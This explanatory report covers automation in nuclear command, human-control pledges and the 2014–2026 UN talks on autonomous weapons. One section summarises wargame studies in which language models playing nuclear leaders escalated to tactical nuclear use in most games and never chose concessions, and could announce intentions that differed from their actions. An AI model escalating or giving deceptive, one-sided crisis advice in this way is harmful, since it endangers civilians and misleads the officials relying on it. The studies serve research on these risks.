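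Software misled Soviet leaders in another way at about the same time. A program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the staff fed it mainly information that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare that autumn, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. People made every decision, but VRYAN's estimates had helped convince them that they were in danger.

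The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, but in most accounts a person makes the final decision.

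Perimeter was a strange commitment because the Soviet government kept it secret from the Americans it might have deterred. According to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed people who had worked on it, one purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. This is probably the best argument for automating part of a nuclear response. It depends on the system doing nothing until bombs have exploded, because a system that launched on a radar warning would have the opposite effect.

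*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the main factor is a government's confidence in its second strike, the weapons that would survive a first attack. A country whose submarines are safe can take hours to respond and has little reason to hand the decision to software, but a country that fears losing everything in the first ten minutes may be tempted to. AI could increase that fear even if no one connects it to a nuclear weapon, because it can combine data from drones and undersea sensors to track mobile launchers and submarines. This would again expose the hidden missiles in the example.

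The article also gives reasons for optimism. Leaders generally dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces test nuclear systems rigorously because they want them to work. AI might reduce false alarms by checking more data than a watch officer can. But it would have to learn what an attack looks like almost entirely from simulations, because no large-scale nuclear attack has ever happened.

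Computers in nuclear command also give an opponent something to hack. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Many players who could hack the other side's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this ability also launched a nuclear attack. An automatic response that is hard to bomb may still be easy to disable by hacking, and an opponent who thinks it has disabled one is no longer deterred by it.

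### Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, promised to keep a person in the loop at every step essential to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

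The American pledge applies to "informing" the president, so it should require a person in the warning process as well as at the moment of launch. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could comply with the statement while software filtered radar signals, classified them as an attack and recommended a reply, leaving a president five minutes to agree. The president would then be in the same position as the officer who approves a finished target file, but with far more at stake.

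No outside body checks any of these political pledges, and they may not outlast the governments that made them. Biden has left office, and a later administration can replace a posture review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in March 2026, still cites the American pledge and the agreement with Xi as signs of a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. But nobody can tell from a statement of intent what orders nuclear forces follow today. Schwartz and Horowitz do not include Russia, the country that built Perimeter, among the states they credit with such commitments.

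The countries that made these pledges probably gave up very little, since none had said it wanted to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. The pledges are still useful because an officer who objects to a proposed system can cite them, and a government that wanted to abandon them openly would have to explain why.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models already help military staff prepare options, so researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries to see what they choose. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The models it tested are now so old that the study is mainly of historical interest.

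In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side could see the other's choice until both had moved.

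At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. It escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six out of eight. A test that covered only open-ended crises would have suggested the model was cautious. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

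The games also included accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. In one of those games it had planned strikes "strictly limited to military targets". These outcomes resemble Schelling's climber slipping off the edge, but the designer chose the accident rate, so it is not evidence about real systems.

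Payne looks for the causes of escalation mainly in the models and their training, but the rules of the game may also explain part of it. On each turn, territory generally shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that kept making concessions would lose, so some of the aggression may be good strategy. But GPT-5.2 held back for long periods under the same rules, so the models' own tendencies must matter too.

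In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, report a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The first crisis ended without a war, though the players carried out nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war either. Then the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

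League and Dawson suggest that the objective, rather than the model's disposition, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing the goals and the type of move separately. That seems like the right next step, and it would be inexpensive. They also warn that running one model a thousand times would measure its tendency precisely but would not show that the tendency is a bias.

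These results don't predict what a president would do in a crisis, because the models have nothing at stake and there has never been a nuclear war to check them against. The models may sometimes only be repeating history. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. The results also don't predict how later models will behave, and newer versions have replaced all three models that Payne tested.

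The simulations are more informative about the advice models give. A staff officer who asks a model how to win by Friday may get much more dangerous options than one who asks how to end the crisis. If the options never include a concession, a tired leader may not think of one. Armed forces that use language models for planning should test each new version with different goals and deadlines before a crisis, and compare its suggestions with those of officers who have not seen its output.

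### Does restraint give rivals an advantage?

One argument against keeping people in control is that rivals may only pretend to do the same. Software determines whether a missile battery waits for an order or fires by itself, and an outsider cannot easily tell which it will do. A country that keeps people in control could then face an enemy that reacts faster. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that the United States might need an automated nuclear response.

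This argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. Most armed forces already accept automatic fire for this purpose, and the nuclear pledges do not forbid it. The argument is much weaker for retaliation. If a country's submarines are safe, a rival that can launch in ten seconds has no advantage over one that takes an hour, because the submarines can still retaliate. In the example, better-hidden missiles deterred the attacker without any automation. Lowther and McGiffin's worry about lost time is a good reason to spend money on protecting weapons and communications first.

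Conventional battles, such as a fight between drone swarms over a strait, fall between these cases because speed helps but does not decide everything. A force that waits for approval of every shot could lose badly to one that doesn't, and an opponent who expects this may be more willing to attack. Commanders can reduce the disadvantage by approving an area, a type of target and a time limit in advance, while still deciding themselves whether to widen the fight.

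Supporters of human control reply that it makes both threats and assurances more believable. Their argument is stronger for assurances, because an opponent has more reason to stop if someone on the other side can notice and order a ceasefire. For threats, the British experiments offer slight evidence of the opposite, since nobody found the threat more believable when Putin kept the final decision. Human control may still make limited threats more believable, because a leader who can stop after one strike can threaten one strike without risking everything.

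Software is hard to check, and if rivals cannot see whether a country keeps people in control, they cannot safely rely on its assurances. Human control still benefits the country by reducing false responses. In the example, keeping the president in charge reduced the chance of at least one false response from 18% to 2%, whatever the attacker believed.

Governments can also make human control more believable by how they respond when something goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies manage dangerous encounters at sea. It would give countries a place to share information about the systems they deploy. If a drone then sank a patrol boat by mistake, an officer could call the other side, explain the failure and say that the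 remaining drones were returning to base, which the other side could check by watching them.

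## The dispute over international rules

An incidents agreement would help two governments after a weapon had done something wrong. Most governments also want rules that apply beforehand and to everyone. They have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### How the CCW works

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has most of its rules about particular weapons in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state has to obey only the protocols it has joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol to cover them.

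The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single party formally objects. Creutz points out that this lets individual great powers block decisions (*Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2026). Even if each party had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass just 28% of the time (0.99^128). In practice, the objections come mainly from countries with a lot of military technology to lose. But those countries also take part because, under consensus, they know nobody can outvote them.

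The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that any party can join, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* summarises them as affirming that the law of armed conflict still applies and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Hardly any government disputed either point.

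In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the task. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. The delegations spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years.

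### Two tiers

The December 18, 2025, draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its description of them is close to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon counts even if a person set the target parameters, so the draft covers the jammed radar munition.

The draft follows the two-tier approach that France and Germany have promoted since 2021. The first tier prohibits states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits them from using a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

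The second tier regulates all other autonomous weapons. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the attack. They should also be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" give it a way to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means the radar munition could comply even though nobody can recall it.

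The first tier adds little, because weapons that are indiscriminate by nature are already illegal. Most of the new content is in the second tier, whose provisions mostly use "should". Still, an officer could learn more from this list than from most national policies, because it names what people have to limit.

The draft does not reach decision-support software such as Maven and Lavender, since a person formally approves each strike.

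### Three ways to describe the human role

At the group's session in March 2026, over 70 states supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Lieber Institute reports that the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The table applies each phrase to the radar munition and to the quadcopters that reportedly attacked everything they detected near Bakhmut. The interpretations are approximate because states have not agreed on definitions.

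| Wording | Radar munition that nobody can recall | Quadcopters that attack everything in an area |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Forbidden on a strict reading, allowed if control before launch is enough | Forbidden on most readings |
| Context-appropriate human judgment and control | Probably allowed where few civilians can enter | Hard to defend, except perhaps where no civilians remain |
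| Good faith human judgement and care | Allowed if the officer decided honestly and carefully | Allowed if the officer honestly and carefully concluded that only enemy fighters were there |

The phrase "context-appropriate" left open when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether it allowed control to be indirect in some situations, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If it does, the phrase permits much of what the United States wants to keep.

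The American wording differs substantially from a requirement of control. Good faith and care concern how people made a decision, whereas control concerns what they can do to a weapon. Suppose an officer carefully studies a munition's test results, but the testers made a mistake and the munition leaves its permitted area. The officer acted in good faith and with care, so nobody has broken the American standard. The state would still have broken a standard of control, because it used a weapon that nobody could keep inside that area. Mainly reckless or dishonest officers would break the American standard, and the law of war already covers most of them.

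The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of September 4. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes that the report describes autonomous weapons and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes. The report no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and it covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft had already replaced them with a requirement that the people responsible be able to adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

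At a preparatory meeting a week later, other governments described what remained, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the United Nations. Italy said that people could exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice. Turkey had already stated that "control" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States accepted the word "control" only after delegations had removed much of what would have given it a specific meaning.

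### What the main governments want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers AI weapons and that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It agreed that human control is important but said each state should decide what form it takes, a position that would leave an international rule with nothing to specify. Russia also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm that war does.

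China took a friendlier tone. It supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. This commits China to little if it still holds to its 2022 paper, whose definition of an unacceptable weapon covers almost nothing that an army would buy.

India wanted the group to keep deliberating, with enough time and without stigmatising new technology. It reminded the others that states "inhabit different security realities" and warned against creating a parallel set of rules outside the group.

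European governments were split. The Lieber Institute reports that in September 2025, France, Germany and 37 other parties declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Britain did not join them and stayed close to the American position. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing, since a few delegations had rewritten parts of the text at the last minute.

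Support for a treaty grew quickly in 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By early September there were 70, or 55% of the membership, which would have been enough to win a vote.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a midweek count that includes states that were only open to negotiating one, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

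Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates talked informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Because France and Germany asked for less than a full protocol, Russia and the United States were under less pressure to accept one.

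The most detailed account of the bargaining is by Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all of its main parts in square brackets, which mark text that somebody disputes. The proposal then shrank in stages:

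- On Friday afternoon it was a "framework protocol", which would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few people seemed to know what the term meant.
- During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the parties were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

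Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. Negotiators agreed a final mandate under which the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and report in 2028. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the group works by consensus, any party can block the text there, and can later block its adoption as a protocol.

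The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, since the group now has to produce an instrument and not just its elements. But a delegation that wants no treaty can attend every meeting until the end of 2028 without making any concessions.

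### Summits and resolutions on military AI in general

Governments discuss decision-support software elsewhere, including at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. China endorsed the first summit's declaration but not the Seoul document.

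The third summit took place in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its organisers wanted to turn the earlier principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the summit's document, "Pathways to Action". Pearson notes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the United States and China both declined, even though the document was not binding. Their refusal weakens the argument that the major powers object only to treaties. It also suggests that support falls as documents move from principles to practice, although a change of government in Washington explains part of the drop.

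The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no country can block its resolutions. It adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 and another the following winter. These resolutions encourage states to discuss every military use of AI, including software that proposes targets, but do not oblige anyone to change their use of it. The exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where Human Rights Watch asked for a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions, were part of this process.

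The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI. Separate talks are convenient for diplomats because they can negotiate fewer issues at a time. But an army could comply with a future protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) by adding a person who approves every target without checking it. Minimum conditions for that approval, such as enough time and independent information, would fit better in an agreement that covered both autonomous weapons and military AI.

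### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States agree that international humanitarian law already regulates these weapons. The United States, whose case is more developed, argues that the law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that people remain accountable for their decisions. It concludes that a new fixed standard would add arbitrary limits to a body of law that adapts to circumstances.

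Supporters of a treaty reply that governments read the same law in different ways. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". If a radar munition hits a clinic that opened after its launch, the legal test is whether the officer took all feasible precautions, but the law sets no maximum age for the officer's information. One state may accept hour-old information and another week-old information, and both can say that they followed the law.

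The CCW's own protocols are good evidence that specific rules can help. A general duty to protect civilians from mines existed before 1996, but the amended mines protocol of that year set measurable maximum failure rates for self-destruct mechanisms. The 1995 blinding laser protocol is a counterexample to Russia's objection to preventive rules. Although the law already prohibited unnecessary suffering, states banned these lasers before armies had used them widely, and both Russia and the United States joined the ban.

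However, blinding lasers were easy to define, and few generals thought they needed them. The argument from existing law is also quite strong against a weak treaty, because a lawful user of autonomous weapons would have to change almost nothing if the parties adopted only the first tier of the rolling text.

### Does dignity forbid delegating the decision to kill?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject them even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person is treated as an object when software kills them because sensor readings matched a profile, since nobody considered whether that particular person had to die.

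A sceptic can answer that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either, and that the gunner may never see them. Soldiers under bombardment would probably not feel more respected because a person had chosen the coordinates. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, the people spared might care more about surviving than about how an army chose its targets.

The comparison with artillery is fair when an officer knows who is in the target area. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches a town for anyone who looks like a fighter, because no person has made a decision about even a group of people. The dignity argument is therefore best suited to a ban on weapons that target people, and it has little force against a gun that shoots down uncrewed missiles. The ICRC (2026) proposes roughly this division. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people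 directly, and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These weapons could not target a bridge, which becomes a military objective only through its use.

The rolling text gave this argument some support by repeating an old clause that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". But the clause doesn't establish that public conscience forbids any particular weapon. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues also found more tolerance for a defensive system without a person in charge than campaigners might expect.

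### Would rules bind only the scrupulous?

The United States also argues that fixed standards would weaken its forces against enemies who face no such limits. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, existing law did not stop Russia from using an autonomous weapon in a city.

The objection that some enemies will not comply also applies to most of the law of war, which armies accept even though some of their enemies torture prisoners and shell hospitals. Armies accept those rules partly because breaking them brings little military benefit, but breaking limits on autonomy may bring more.

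How much a law-abiding force would lose depends on the rule. It would lose a lot under a treaty that required live control over every engagement, but much less under the December draft, which an officer could satisfy by setting limits before launch. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still let forces use them against missiles, radars and drones, where speed matters most. American warnings about rigid standards are persuasive against the strictest proposals but not against the text that was actually under discussion.

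Rules can also affect states that ignore them. The Russian drones contained ordinary commercial computers. A treaty could require its members to investigate how such parts reach weapons makers, although cheap electronics are hard to control. It could also make it harder for companies to sell autonomous weapons to the many governments that had joined.

### Can anyone verify compliance?

Inspectors can count missiles and watch workers destroy them, but they might not be able to tell from a drone's airframe, camera and computer whether it needs an operator's approval to attack, because that can depend on one setting. A government could show them the version that requires approval and install the other that night. It would also be reluctant to reveal the code, because an enemy could use it to find ways to fool the weapon.

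Hardware provides some evidence, such as the missing antennas that Ukrainian investigators reported. But a drone that has an antenna may not be using it.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking individual attacks instead. Each time an operator approved an engagement, the system would save a record of what the operator saw and did. Software would compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if recomputed after the record was changed. The state would give the hash to a treaty organisation straight away and keep the record secret. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

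This would make it very hard to edit a record after the event and would reveal little in peacetime. But it would not expose a record that was false from the start, and a state could carry out some attacks without creating any record. Inspectors would also need a way to connect wreckage to a particular entry. The method would therefore work best for a state that wanted to prove its innocence.

Many weapons treaties work without strong verification, including the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. But the 1972 convention banning biological weapons also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. Weak verification matters more when a state could gain more by cheating. A few hidden drones that hunt people would not change the balance between two large armies, but thousands of swarms that attack without human approval might.

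The rolling text did not provide for outside inspections. It called on states to investigate incidents themselves and encouraged them to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily. The United States and India both told the preparatory meeting that they favoured such exchanges. Governments could begin them before agreeing on a treaty, and the results would show how far their interpretations of the law differ.

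### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to act elsewhere. States have done this before. In 1996 the CCW parties agreed on mine rules that many governments considered too weak, so Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa. The General Assembly offers another route. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

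| | Protocol inside the CCW | Treaty outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block it | Any party | Nobody, if the members decide by majority |
| Likely content | Close to existing law | Clearer prohibitions, perhaps including weapons that target people |
| Major military powers | Take part in the talks, and may still decline to join | Mostly absent at first |
| Earliest result | After the expert group reports in 2028 | Possibly sooner, as with mines |

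The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the mine ban, yet trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and for many years American forces hardly used them. A treaty can influence countries outside it by making a weapon disreputable. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the mine ban because they feared Russia.

Autonomous weapons are harder to prohibit by treaty than mines were. Photographs of children who had lost legs made the harm of mines obvious, and many officers thought armies could manage without them. Autonomy is a function that software can add to almost any weapon, and the largest military powers regard it as central to future wars. European members of an outside treaty would also have to decide how to respond when American forces beside them used weapons it prohibited.

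An outside treaty might also attract fewer states than the 98 counted. South Africa wants negotiations but has warned against moving them out of the CCW, because competing forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and Japan also want to stay in the CCW, and Russia calls discussion anywhere else counterproductive. Russia's warning is not very persuasive, since it used its veto to prevent negotiations in the CCW, the forum it prefers.

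Panama raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention. Under that article, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, as long as the majority includes at least 18 states. However, the conference must adopt the protocol in the same way that states adopted the convention, by consensus. Russia could therefore still block any protocol, even though it could not stop the conference from meeting.

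States that want a treaty could separately draft a ban on weapons that target people while the expert group works until 2028, then offer the draft to the CCW first. Small delegations would struggle to attend both sets of meetings. But a finished text would give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain that they did not have in November, because blocking the protocol would no longer prevent a treaty.
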